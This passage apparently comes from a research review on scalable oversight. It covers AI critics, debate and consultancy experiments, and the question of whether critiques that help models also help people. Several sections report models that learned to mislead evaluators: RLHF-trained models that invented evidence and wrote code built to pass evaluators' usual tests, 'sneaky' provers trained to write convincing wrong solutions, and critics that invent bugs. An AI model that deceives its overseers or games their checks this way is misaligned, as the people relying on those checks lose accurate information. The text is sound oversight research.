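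Readers preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63 per cent of cases on code with naturally occurring errors, and in more than 80 per cent on code with inserted bugs. CriticGPT also caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the programs alone, although these contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about fifty minutes on each program. McAleese and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, and then to gaps in their knowledge, for example of particular software libraries. They accept that some people could surely outperform the critic.

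The model also invented bugs and raised trivial objections, known as nitpicks, much more often than people did. Training reduced these faults compared with ChatGPT but didn't remove them. Critiques that made more claims were more likely to include the real bug and more likely to include a false one. To control this trade-off, McAleese and colleagues generated 28 candidate critiques for each program and chose the one with the highest value of

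reward model score + w × number of passages criticised

A larger weight w favours longer critiques, which catch more real problems but also report more spurious ones. McAleese and colleagues say they do not know what balance between the two would most help human annotators.

Whether critiques help depends on the reader's final decisions, as an invented example shows. Suppose 20 of 100 programs have a serious bug. A brief critic reports the bug in 12 of them and invents a serious bug in 5 of the 80 sound programs. A wordy critic reports 16 of the real bugs and invents a serious bug in 24 of the sound programs. A reader who rejects every program that a critic objects to makes 87 correct decisions with the brief critic and 72 with the wordy one. A test on the buggy programs alone would favor the wordy critic, 16 to 12. Both of the code test sets that McAleese and colleagues used contained only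 programs with known bugs, so they could not measure how often a critic would lead someone to reject a sound program.

A careful reader can discard some of the false claims. In another condition, contractors could edit a critique by CriticGPT, and they often deleted some of its comments. Their final critiques covered the serious problems better than critiques by contractors working alone. They contained fewer invented bugs and nitpicks than CriticGPT's own critiques but more than those people wrote without it, so some of the critic's errors survived human review.

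Another test came closer to measuring a final judgement. CriticGPT reviewed answers from ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated flawless. Most were not about code. When CriticGPT claimed to find a problem, contractors re-examined the answer with the critique. In 24 per cent of these cases, they said the critique had found something that substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor rated answers already rated flawless, without a critique, only 6 per cent received a similarly low rating.

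The critic clearly changed people's assessments and probably improved many of them, since contractors rejected most of its objections. But no one compared the new ratings with a known truth. The two percentages also describe different groups of answers, because the first covers only those in which the critic claimed to find a problem.

Later work on scientific peer review has the same limitation. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) describes a randomised experiment at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in which a language model gave optional feedback on 20,000 reviews. Of the reviewers who received feedback, 27 per cent revised their reviews. The revised reviews were 80 words longer, and assessors judged them more informative. In a separate survey of 308 researchers, 57.4 per cent found GPT-4's comments on papers helpful, and 82.4 per cent preferred them to at least some human reviews.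 Neither result measures whether reviewers became better at recognising sound papers.

### When people judge critiques of critiques

Checking a critique may be easier than writing one, just as checking an answer can be easier than producing it. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested whether checking remains easier when people review critiques of critiques. They mainly measured whether people chose the right answer to multiple-choice questions, so the study directly addresses whether people reach correct final judgements.

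The participants were 32 graduates, most of whom had worked full-time in data annotation. In the experiment with AI, they answered difficult questions from mathematics and English examinations. At the first level, a participant answered alone. At the second, the participant read two answers by a Qwen2.5 model before deciding. At the third, the participant also read two critiques by the model, each comparing the two answers and ending with its own conclusion. A fourth level added two critiques of those critiques. The table gives the percentage of questions that participants answered correctly.

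| Examination and model size | Alone | With two answers | With answers and critiques | With a further level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B | 43.8 | 53.1 | 56.3 | 54.7 |
| Mathematics, 72B | 43.8 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 65.6 |
| English, 7B | 34.4 | 59.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 |
| English, 72B | 34.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 | 71.9 |

Wen, Lou and colleagues emphasise that people were usually more accurate than the model had been at the level they were reviewing. In mathematics, for example, the larger model's answers were right 63.3 per cent of the time, and people who read two of them were right 68.8 per cent of the time. This is encouraging for oversight, because the model was more accurate on these questions than the participants were on their own, but it doesn't show what the critiques contributed.

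The effect of the critiques is the difference between the second and third columns of results. Most of the improvement came from seeing the model's answers, which raised accuracy by 9 to 33 points. Adding the critiques changed it by +3.1, +1.6, +7.8 and −3.1 points. The percentages fit tests of 64 questions each, so people gave two, one and five more correct answers with critiques in the first three tests and two fewer in the fourth. That is a net gain of six in 256, which could easily be chance.

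Even this step does not isolate the effect of the reasons given in the critiques. Each critique ended with an answer, so the participants saw two more answers as well as two more arguments. Wen, Lou and colleagues could have separated the two effects by showing another group only the critics' answers. They also removed questions that the model always or never answered correctly. This made sense for their purpose, but the remaining questions were those on which a second opinion from the same model was most likely to differ from the first.

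Their experiment with critiques written by people provides better evidence, because it includes comparisons at equal effort. Participants took five tests, and their accuracy rose at each stage on all five. In mathematics it rose from 66.3 per cent alone to 82.5 per cent after reading two answers and 90.6 per cent after also reading two critiques. Part of that rise was bound to happen, since more people had worked on each question by the last stage.

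Wen, Lou and colleagues therefore compared the last stage with a majority vote among participants who had read only answers, with enough voters to match the total effort. The advantage of reading critiques shrank to 4.0 points in mathematics and 2.6 in a test of visual reasoning. In the other three tests it was 1.0, 0.2 and zero. On four of the five tests, participants who read critiques needed less time than those who read only answers. So human critiques seem to help people a little more than the same effort spent on voting, but the benefit of the model's critiques remains unproven.

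### Debates before human judges

Researchers have been measuring whether people reach the right answer for longer in experiments on debate, where the early results were negative. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* by Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), people who knew a text wrote a convincing argument for the right answer to a question about it and another for a wrong answer. Judges who had not read the whole text were no more accurate with the arguments than without them. The same team added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), and the arguments again made little difference to judges' accuracy.

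Later studies found that debate helped when judges could see only the passages of the text that debaters quoted. For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Julian Michael and colleagues hired competitive debaters from New York University to argue about short stories of 5,000 to 8,000 words. Judges were more accurate after a debate than after consultancy. The team also compared human and AI debaters and found evidence that more skilled arguers made judges more accurate in debate but less accurate in consultancy. *Empirical Progress on Debate* reports that Akbir Khan and colleagues found the same advantage in 2024 with language models debating and people judging.

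These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies made different comparisons. Parrish and colleagues compared judging with arguments to judging without them, while Michael and colleagues compared two ways of presenting arguments to judges who would otherwise have had to guess, with a 50% chance of being right. When a judge's only evidence is quotations from a hidden story, almost any reliable quotation is valuable. An engineer who can read and run a program already has much more evidence, so a critique has to add something to it to be useful.

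### True and false objections

A more recent experiment recorded people's beliefs before they heard any arguments. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people to judge factual claims about COVID-19, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical ones. Experts had already checked the claims against journal articles. Half of the participants held mainstream views about COVID-19 and half were sceptical. Each participant judged whether a claim was true, spent three rounds questioning either two debaters on opposite sides or a single consultant whose side the researchers had chosen at random, and then judged the claim again. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, played all the advisers and had access to relevant sources.

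The share of correct judgements rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent over 448 debates, but fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent over 448 consultancies. The ten-point difference between the final percentages is unlikely to be due to chance, though the 4.7-point difference among sceptical participants alone could be.

The consultancies are the half more useful for understanding critics, because a person who reads one critique also hears only one side. The table groups them by whether the consultant agreed with the person's first answer and whether the consultant's position was true.

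| Consultant's position | Sessions | Right at first | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreed with a wrong answer | 83 | 0% | 74.7% |
| Disagreed with a right answer | 140 | 100% | 49.3% |
| Agreed with a right answer | 135 | 100% | 89.6% |
| Agreed with a wrong answer | 90 | 0% | 18.9% |

People changed their answers about three-quarters of the time when an objection was true and about half the time when it was false. They could therefore tell true objections from false ones to some extent, but were far from reliable. They also faced more false objections than true ones, because their first answers were more often right than wrong. In response to the consultants' objections, people corrected about 62 wrong answers and abandoned about 71 right ones, and accuracy in those sessions fell from 62.8 to 58.7 per cent.

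The threshold formula from the earlier section on verdicts applies here, with the person in place of the solver. If f is 0.747 and s is 0.507, then f / (f + s) is about 0.60. At these rates, objecting improves readers' final answers only when the first answer has less than about a 60 per cent chance of being right. Rewarding a critic for changing readers' minds would not discourage it from objecting above that threshold.

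The participants in these sessions could question the consultant, so someone who reads a short written critique might respond differently. Participants with mainstream views gave up a right answer after 60.5 per cent of false objections, compared with 39.1 per cent for sceptical participants, although each figure comes from fewer than 80 sessions.

Rahman and colleagues also asked people how confident they were and calculated a Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a correct judgement, 0 for an incorrect one). Lower scores are better, and someone who always reports 50 per cent confidence gets 0.25. The score was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies, so people who had heard a single adviser would have scored better by always reporting 50 per cent confidence. A critic that leaves readers wrong and more confident can do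 more harm than one that fails to help, because confident readers are less likely to ask for another check.

### Text trained for human approval

If model judges are the problem, an obvious remedy is to train on people's reactions instead. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how such training affects the people who evaluate the models' outputs. They trained models to write answers, not critiques, but the question-answering model also had to argue for its answer, which makes its task similar to a consultant's.

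That model, based on Llama 2 7B from 2023, read a long passage and chose between two answers to a question about it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained it with two reward models, one based on people's assessments of similar arguments and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, where users choose the better of two responses. For programming, they trained a 7B model from DeepSeek. A pilot study had shown that human evaluators mostly relied on two or three simple tests of their own, so they set the reward to 1 if the program passed the two simplest tests for the problem and 0 otherwise.

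The researchers then recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge outputs from before and after training. The readers had three minutes for each answer and access to the passage. The students had ten minutes for each program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and training reward | Evaluators' errors before | Evaluators' errors after | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
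|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, assessments of arguments | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Evaluators approved more outputs after training, by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, but the outputs were hardly more often correct. In the first row, the evaluators were wrong 58.5 per cent of the time about a choice between two answers, which is worse than random guessing. Carelessness doesn't explain the change, because readers used the full three minutes both before and after training, and the students spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests.

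The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and argued for wrong answers more consistently. Before training, it sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which readers noticed. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so the students had to depend on their tests, and its faulty programs could pass all of the three to five tests that a student wrote. Running a test lets people check an answer without trusting its source, but it offers little protection if training rewarded the model for passing the kind of test people usually run.

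The causes of these results are disputed. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs may account for much of the effect. In the question-answering experiments, the training program cut the stories so short that about 86 to 88 per cent of examples lacked the information needed to determine the right answer. The model could still learn to give convincing answers to those questions without being able to learn the correct ones.

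Chandna and colleagues repeated the Chatbot Arena reward experiment, one of the original three. With a newer Llama model and some minor corrections, the misleading behaviour disappeared, though the model still learned little of use. When they also fixed the bugs, training greatly improved the model's accuracy. These results are serious objections to the claim that ordinary RLHF produces misleading models. Chandna and colleagues do not question the more general claim that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people.

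The dispute is about what happened in training and does not affect the finding that people who read the resulting text accepted many more wrong answers than before. Wen, Zhong and colleagues also trained models on actual correctness, and those models' mistakes misled evaluators far less often. So a reward based on human reactions, like one based on a model's reactions, does not guarantee that people will be better informed.

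The bug may unintentionally make the experiment more relevant to scalable oversight, because it created a model that could not work out the truth but could still learn what evaluators would accept. A critic is in a similar position when it reviews work that is too difficult for it, and its raters may be unable to notice. CriticGPT's raters could check its critiques against a bug they had inserted themselves, but raters cannot do this when nobody knows what is wrong with the answer.

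## Does a critique that works on a model also work on a person?

Researchers could answer this question directly by training a critic on a solver's revisions, showing its critiques to people, and measuring how often those people judge the original answers correctly. No published study seems to have done this. A topic search on the preprint server arXiv found none, though it could have missed one among later papers that cite work by Xi, Xie and Yu and their colleagues.

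Yu and colleagues came closest to testing this. They collected people's preferences between critiques, and also preferences between the revised answers that LLaMA-2-7B-Chat wrote from those critiques. The table shows how far the critic trained on revisions led each of the three other critics, as the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost. Each figure covers 40 answers.

| Task | Original model: critiques | Original model: revisions | Preference-trained critic: critiques | Preference-trained critic: revisions | 70B model: critiques | 70B model: revisions |
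|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | +30.0 | +32.5 | −17.5 | −7.5 | +72.5 | +12.5 |
| Summaries | +45.0 | +32.5 | +20.0 | +10.0 | +65.0 | +25.0 |
| Questions | +20.0 | −5.0 | −7.5 | +10.0 | +67.5 | +40.0 |
| Mathematics | +30.0 | +40.0 | +20.0 | +37.5 | +10.0 | +17.5 |
| Programming | +30.0 | +12.5 | +27.5 | +52.5 | +37.5 | +2.5 |

In 13 of the 15 comparisons, the critic whose critiques people preferred also produced the revisions they preferred. But the sizes of the two leads were only loosely related, with a correlation of about 0.4. On programming, people preferred the trained critic's critiques to the 70B model's by 37.5 points, but its revisions by only 2.5 points. It is mildly encouraging that the same critic usually led on both, although this would also happen if one critic were better at most things. These preferences also don't show whether people judged the answers correctly.

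Researchers have sometimes used a model's response to a critique as a stand-in for a person's. Saunders and colleagues wanted critiques that would help people, but they tested usefulness partly by comparing a model's revisions with and without critiques. That comparison is evidence about people only if critiques that help a model also help a person.

### Reasons for and against transfer

The main reason to expect a critique that helps a solver model to also help a person is that both read the same language. Language models learned from text that people wrote, so "the loop stops one item too early" should direct both readers to the same line. If accurate descriptions of errors help solvers most, a refinement reward will favour critiques that also help people.

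Some evidence suggests that critics learn to locate errors. *RefCritic* (2025) describes a critic trained with rewards for correct verdicts and for successful revisions. It learned to identify the wrong step in mathematical solutions, although neither reward depended on naming the step. A person could use that information too, but much of this ability may come from the reward for verdicts.

The KL penalty is another reason, since it keeps the critic close to a model that already wrote ordinary prose.

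A critique that works on a model may not work on a person, because an overseer may lack the knowledge to judge it. A solver trained on thousands of sorting programs can act on "this needs a stable sort", but an overseer who doesn't know the term can't tell whether the complaint is right. Length matters too, since a solver can process a two-thousand-word critique in seconds, while a person with ten programs to review will skim it. Their biases may also differ. The judge in the experiments of Kenton and colleagues favoured longer critiques, but a busy engineer might prefer shorter ones. Some phrases may also change a model's behaviour for reasons unrelated to their meaning.

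Even if critiques that help a solver usually help a person too, training a critic to help the solver improves its usefulness to a person by less. Suppose a critic writes 16 critiques of an answer and a developer keeps the one that helps the solver most. If usefulness is normally distributed, that critique will be about 1.77 standard deviations better than average for the solver. If the correlation between usefulness to the solver and usefulness to a person is 0.4, it will be only about 0.4 × 1.77 = 0.7 standard deviations better than average for a person.

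This calculation assumes that the correlation stays the same among the most effective critiques. That may be reasonable when a developer picks from a model's ordinary outputs. But reinforcement learning can produce text that the original model would almost never have written, and the correlation could be much weaker for that text.

### Solutions written for a smaller model

The best evidence for transfer comes from an experiment on solutions rather than critiques. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family, the prover, to solve school mathematics problems in a way that a much smaller model, the verifier, could check. A solution is legible if a reader can follow it well enough to spot any errors.

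The prover played two roles. In the helpful role it had to write right solutions that the verifier found convincing, and in the sneaky role it had to write convincing wrong ones. Training went in rounds. At the start of each round, the researchers trained a new verifier to score right solutions above wrong ones, using examples from earlier provers. They then trained the prover against it. If V′ is the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for a batch of solutions to the same problem, the prover's reward was

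V′ if V′ > 0 and the solution suits the role

−V′ if V′ > 0 and the solution does not suit the role

−1 if V′ ≤ 0

A helpful prover therefore earned a positive reward only if it was right and more convincing than its own average. Kirchner and colleagues prove that in an idealised version of this game, a stable outcome corresponds to a helpful prover that is always right and always believed, and a verifier that no wrong solution can fool. The proof covers only the verifier in the game, so they tested separately whether people could check the solutions.

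Seventy-five contractors had 45 seconds per solution to decide whether it was correct, and made 15,983 judgements on an even mix of right and wrong solutions. Such judgements are better evidence than preferences or ratings. The contractors became faster and more accurate over successive rounds of the helpful prover's training. By the end, they judged its solutions about as well as those of the model before training, although the trained prover solved considerably more problems.

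The researchers also trained a prover that was rewarded only for right answers. It solved more problems than the helpful prover, but the contractors' accuracy and speed fell noticeably when they read its solutions. This prover began to solve each problem in several ways, and later its text became largely unintelligible. The contractors' accuracy fell most on problems that the prover could not solve reliably, which are the ones an overseer most needs to be able to check.

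This prover, which was rewarded only for right answers, had the same small KL penalty as the others, so the penalty did not keep its writing readable. That weakens one of the arguments for transfer, though the comparison is unfair to refinement training, where a critic must write something its solver can use.

Text that misleads a model may also mislead a person. In a pilot study, contractors became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions as its training went on. In one published example, two flatmates split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet. A gallon of paint covers 400 square feet and costs $50. The solution miscalculates 1,150 divided by 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it rounds up to four gallons instead of three and gives each flatmate's share as $100 instead of $75. The other steps are correct, and a reader in a hurry could easily miss the error.

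The same pilot included a prover rewarded only for convincing the verifier, even with wrong solutions, which is close to an agreement reward. The verifiers became harder to fool over the rounds, but people's accuracy did not change significantly. Kirchner and colleagues warn that the pilot had design flaws. Only ten people took part, and they saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue could have affected the results.

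Transfer also depended on the verifier's size relative to the prover's. When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, training became unstable and the solutions degenerated. One answered a question about a man's age with "a total of 385 dollars". When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover solved problems well but its solutions were hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out bad training settings as the cause, but they suspected that a very small verifier can't check anything and that a prover can easily anticipate the mistakes of a verifier like itself.

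This is a concern for critics, because Xie and colleagues started their critic and solver from the same model. They also kept the solver fixed, whereas Kirchner and colleagues kept retraining their verifier on text written to fool it. The experiment by Kirchner and colleagues therefore shows that writing for a model can help people, but under conditions that refinement training usually lacks. Checking a critique also requires comparing it with another text, whereas a solution sets out its own steps for the reader to check.

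Kirchner and colleagues suggest having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution for a reader. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) describes a translator model that rewrote a fixed solver's solutions to be easier to check without harming accuracy. The evidence that the solutions became more legible is qualitative, and the paper lists human evaluation as future work.

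### Arguments chosen by a model

A developer can also use a model reader to select text instead of training the writer. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) selected arguments about short stories this way, for judges who could not read the stories. GPT-4-Turbo, a model from 2023, wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a preference model picked the one it scored as most persuasive. With these arguments, people were right 88 per cent of the time after debates and 78 per cent after consultancies, compared with 60 per cent when they saw only the question and the two answers.

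So people could learn something from arguments that a model had selected. But these figures do not show that the selection helped, because there is no comparison with unselected arguments.

Khan and colleagues made that comparison with model judges. In debates, stronger selection made the judges more accurate, and the more persuasive debaters also improved accuracy when different models judged them. In consultancies, stronger selection made the judges less accurate, because consultants who defended wrong answers gained more from selection than those who defended right ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that their models, already trained on human feedback, started out arguing well for right answers and badly for wrong ones, so the arguments for wrong answers had more room to improve.

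Consultancy, the closer match to a critic's situation, was also where people and models responded most differently:

| Judge | No arguments | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Debate raised the accuracy of both human and model judges by 28 points over judging with no arguments. Consultancy raised it by 18 points for people but only 6 for models. The comparison is rough, partly because Khan and colleagues selected their 21 human judges from 30 candidates based on the quality of their work. Still, a developer who tested these consultants only on model judges would have badly underestimated how much they help people. With other text, the same test could lead a developer to overestimate the benefit to people.

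The model judges were strongly biased towards arguments in certain positions and towards longer ones, so Khan and colleagues ran each debate twice, once in each order, and limited the length of arguments. Without such controls, selection by a model could favour features that give a person no information. The arguments were also unusually easy to trust in one respect, because a program marked which quotations really appeared in the story. A critique of a proof or a research plan rarely comes with a comparable check.

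### Text that models follow and text that people find clear

Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?*, tested whether reasoning that guides one model also guides others, then asked people about the reasoning. They took the reasoning one model wrote about a problem, removed any statement of the answer, and gave the rest to other models. On 100 medical calculations, sharing the reasoning raised the rate at which the models agreed with each other from 25 per cent to as much as 66 per cent.

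Answers that agreed were often wrong. GPT-OSS-20B, a model from 2025, got 45 per cent of the calculations right with no written reasoning, but only 24 per cent after reading the reasoning of a model less than a tenth of its size.

Fifteen researchers in computer science or healthcare then rated reasoning produced in four different ways. The kinds that produced more agreement between models got higher ratings for clarity and ease of following. The accuracy of the models that read the reasoning was less closely related to people's ratings. With only four kinds to compare, these relationships are suggestive at best, but they fit the idea that a text one reader can follow easily is easy for another to follow.

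But a person can easily understand an argument that is wrong. The participants rated how well they understood the reasoning, and many lacked the medical knowledge to use it. They may have preferred text that would also have led them to the wrong answer.

Pal and colleagues found that training a model could make its reasoning more influential without making the models that read it more accurate. They trained two small models with reinforcement learning on the medical calculations and gave the reasoning each produced before and after training to five other models. With the first, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, training raised agreement among the five models from 11 to 39 per cent, while their average accuracy went from 30 to 29 per cent. With the second, a Llama model, agreement rose from 25 to 46 per cent and accuracy from 25 to 44. A developer who measured only agreement would have counted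 both as successes.

Another comparison suggests the opposite. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) used different kinds of written reasoning to train four small Llama and Qwen models to answer questions about which events in a passage happened at the same time. Three of the four models learned most from DeepSeek-R1's raw reasoning, less from summaries or explanations of it, and least from short, correct reasoning that a program had generated.

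Twenty-five people rated each kind of text on a five-point scale. The raw reasoning scored 3.46 and the program's reasoning 4.84 on whether people could follow each step without confusion. On mental demand, where a lower score is better, they scored 4.65 and 2.31. The raw reasoning, which was best for most of the models, was therefore the hardest for people to read.

The result bears only indirectly on critics, because the models used the text as training data. A model that trains on thousands of examples may pick up habits from long, repetitive reasoning, even if that reasoning wouldn't help a reader who sees one example. A solver reading a critique is like that reader, so the experiment by Pal and colleagues is closer to refinement. Neither study used critiques or measured whether people judged answers correctly.

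In Bhambri and colleagues' study, the rating for following each step rose from 3.46 to 4.54 when GPT-4o-mini condensed the raw reasoning to under 100 words. People's difficulty probably came largely from length and presentation, which another model can improve. But a summary doesn't make a false claim true, and it may leave out the details a person would need to check.

### Prompts that read as nonsense

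Some text changes a model's behaviour without meaning anything to a person. *RLPrompt* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2022) used reinforcement learning to find prompts of two or five tokens (words or parts of words) for RoBERTa and GPT-2, two language models from 2019. The model that read the prompts stayed fixed, and the reward depended on its output. A refinement reward has the same structure, with a critique in place of the prompt.

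The five-token prompts led to an average accuracy of 75.8 per cent in classifying texts from seven datasets by sentiment or topic, compared with 68.6 per cent for prompts written by people. Many of the learned prompts were gibberish, such as "Parameters Comparison )=( Compare either", which made GPT-2 rewrite sentences with a different sentiment.

Deng and colleagues then restricted the search to fluent prompts, which ruled out the most effective ones for these models. The readable prompts it found, such as "I love my life (", worked much less well. For example, the score for preserving the original sentence's content fell from 72.1 to 52.4.

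The nonsense prompts also worked on models other than the ones they were learned with. Prompts learned with a small model often did as well or better on a larger one, while prompts learned with a larger model lost much more of their effect on smaller ones. Some prompts also transferred between RoBERTa and GPT-2, although the two models process text differently.

Pairing a critic with a new solver, as Xie and colleagues did with GPT-4o, shows that the critiques did not depend on one solver's peculiarities. But if gibberish can work on several models, success with a second model doesn't show that a person would understand the critiques.

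A modern critic is unlikely to write gibberish. Deng and colleagues' method had no readable feedback to start from, and each classification prompt was the same for every input. A critic starts as a model that writes ordinary sentences, is usually penalised for drifting from that starting point, and has to respond to a particular answer. RoBERTa and GPT-2 also predate instruction tuning, so the most effective prompts for current solvers may well be clearer. A modern critic is more likely to write a critique that reads well but works partly because of a stock phrase such as "rewrite the whole function".

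## What makes a reader check a critique instead of trusting it?

A critique makes a checkable claim when it gives the reader something to test, such as "The program prints 4 when the input is 0, and it should print 1." An instruction like "Rewrite the whole function" contains nothing to test. The opposite of a checkable claim is testimony, a statement that the reader accepts on the critic's authority.

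The same sentence in a critique can be a checkable claim or testimony, depending on who reads it. An engineer can check the claim about input 0 by running the program, but a manager who takes the critic's word for it is relying on testimony. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the critic bluffed a weakened judge with invented quotations, which the judge could have looked for in the solution but didn't. A critique therefore informs its reader safely only if it makes a claim the reader can test and the reader tests it.

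### One critique and a weaker judge

In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when a model judge benefits from a critic. For each problem, one model wrote a solution and then critiqued it under separate instructions. The critic could agree or disagree with the solution and had to explain why. A weaker model from the same family, and usually the same generation, judged whether the solution was right. The study involved no model training.

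The problems came from programming competitions and from ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. The June 2026 version of the study added competition mathematics.

The judge saw either the solution alone, the solution with one critique, the solution with further arguments for it by the solver (consultancy), or a full debate in which the solver and critic also replied to each other. The study scores the judge by macro-F1. In the notation used earlier for the judge's verdicts, this is the average of two scores:

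F1 for right solutions = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

F1 for wrong solutions = 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN)

If 60 of 100 solutions are right and the judge accepts all of them, it is 60 per cent accurate. Its F1 is 0.75 for right solutions and 0 for wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is only 0.375.

On code and logic, macro-F1 was higher with debate than with consultancy by 14.0, 14.0 and 15.7 points out of 100 for three pairs of models. Debate made no clear difference for the other two pairs (+1.4 and −0.2). The table also includes results for mathematics, with all scores multiplied by 100.

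| Task | Stronger and weaker model | Solution alone | With one critique | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, 35B | 66.1 | 84.6 | 69.2 | 83.3 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, 20B | 78.9 | 77.3 | 77.7 | 79.1 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 72.9 | 75.2 | 74.1 | 73.9 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3 Flash | 71.9 | 89.6 | 76.6 | 90.6 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6, 4.5 | 62.1 | 76.1 | 61.5 | 77.3 |
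| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B, 35B | 64.1 | 70.9 | 53.5 | 69.0 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B, 20B | 75.0 | 72.7 | 68.2 | 74.6 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 62.5 | 54.1 | 57.5 |

Elasky and colleagues count gains in five of eight cases because they compare debate with consultancy. Comparing the solution alone with the solution and one critique better shows what a critique contributes. By that measure, the judge gained between 6.8 and 18.5 points in four cases and changed by no more than 2.3 in the others. The case that no longer counts as a gain is gpt-oss on mathematics. That judge did best with the solution alone, the solver's arguments made it worse, and debate only brought it back to about its original level.

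The replies in a full debate made almost no difference to the judge's verdicts. For the three pairs that gained on code and logic, the judge gave the same verdict with and without the replies on 94 to 99 per cent of problems.

A commenter on the study pointed out that macro-F1 can favour debate simply because debate makes the judge accept fewer solutions. Elasky and colleagues responded by reporting gains in plain accuracy of 7.6 points for the large Qwen pair on code and 10.8 and 10.9 points for the two pairs on logic. Debate still improved accuracy, but by less than it improved macro-F1. The gain also depends on the judge's instructions, since a simpler prompt halved the large Qwen pair's macro-F1 gain on code to 7.3 points.

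### Checking and deferring

Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge treats the critic's claims as something to verify.

The clearest evidence of the critic's advantage comes from a test on the code problems that replaced the judge with a model as strong as the critic. The gain from one critique fell from 18.5 points to 4.6. The critique was as good as before, but the new judge could already do most of the judging alone. All the stronger models were better at judging solutions than at producing them, but this did not predict where a critic would help. A critic that is better at checking than solving can still have nothing to offer a judge that checks equally well.

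The researchers had Claude Opus review transcripts of correct verdicts and record whether the judge had done its own verification, such as tracing the program on an input. The table gives the percentage of these transcripts in which the judge had done so.

| Judge and task | Solution alone | With one critique |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B, code | 94 | 97 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, logic | 78 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, logic | 98 | 100 |
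| gpt-oss-20B, code | 67 | 16 |
| Qwen3-4B, code | 61 | 25 |

Two of the judges checked the program far less when they had a critique, which they could summarise instead of examining the program themselves. The same two judges gained nothing on code. But no person confirmed Claude's ratings, and there are only five pairs of models. The critic also had no advantage in the two pairs where the judge checked less, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the critic's advantage from that of the judge's checking.

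The judges in the first three rows may also have been less independent than their high rates suggest. The Qwen3.5-35B judge had a recall of 0.875 on problems where the critic was right, meaning roughly that it classified 87.5 per cent of those cases correctly, but only 0.466 where the critic was wrong. Some of this drop is expected, because the critic tends to be wrong on harder problems. Even so, the researchers conclude that the judge is "likely just rubber stamping", although it was told to verify the solution for itself.

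The two findings can both be true. The review covered only correct verdicts, and a judge can write a long check that would have reached the same verdict on a wrong solution. Judge and critic may also share blind spots, since they always came from the same model family. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) similarly argues that the benefit of combining human and AI judgements depends on the two making different errors and on having a way to exploit the difference.

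Telling a judge to check had mixed results. The original prompt told the judge to trace an example and to distrust the solver's defence of its own work, among other things. Removing these instructions raised the Qwen3.5-35B judge's score on solutions alone by 8.5 points and lowered the gpt-oss judge's by 6.9. In one case under the original prompt, the larger Qwen pair's judge rejected a correct program for a supposed bug that the line above it ruled out. Elasky and colleagues suspect that the demand for a counterexample encouraged the judge to invent one.

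### A tree and a circle

Two of the published cases show what checking a critique involves, though their full transcripts differ from Elasky and colleagues' summaries.

In one problem, a program had to build a tree with n points whose subtree sizes added up to a given number s, or say that no such tree existed. The size of a point's subtree is the number of points at or below it. The smallest possible total is 2n − 1, but the program turned down only totals below n, so it accepted some impossible requests. A judge that saw only the program tried the examples from the problem statement and an easy case of its own, and accepted the program. After a debate, the judge tried n = 3 and s = 3. The program answered "Yes" and produced a tree with a total of 5, so the judge rejected the program.

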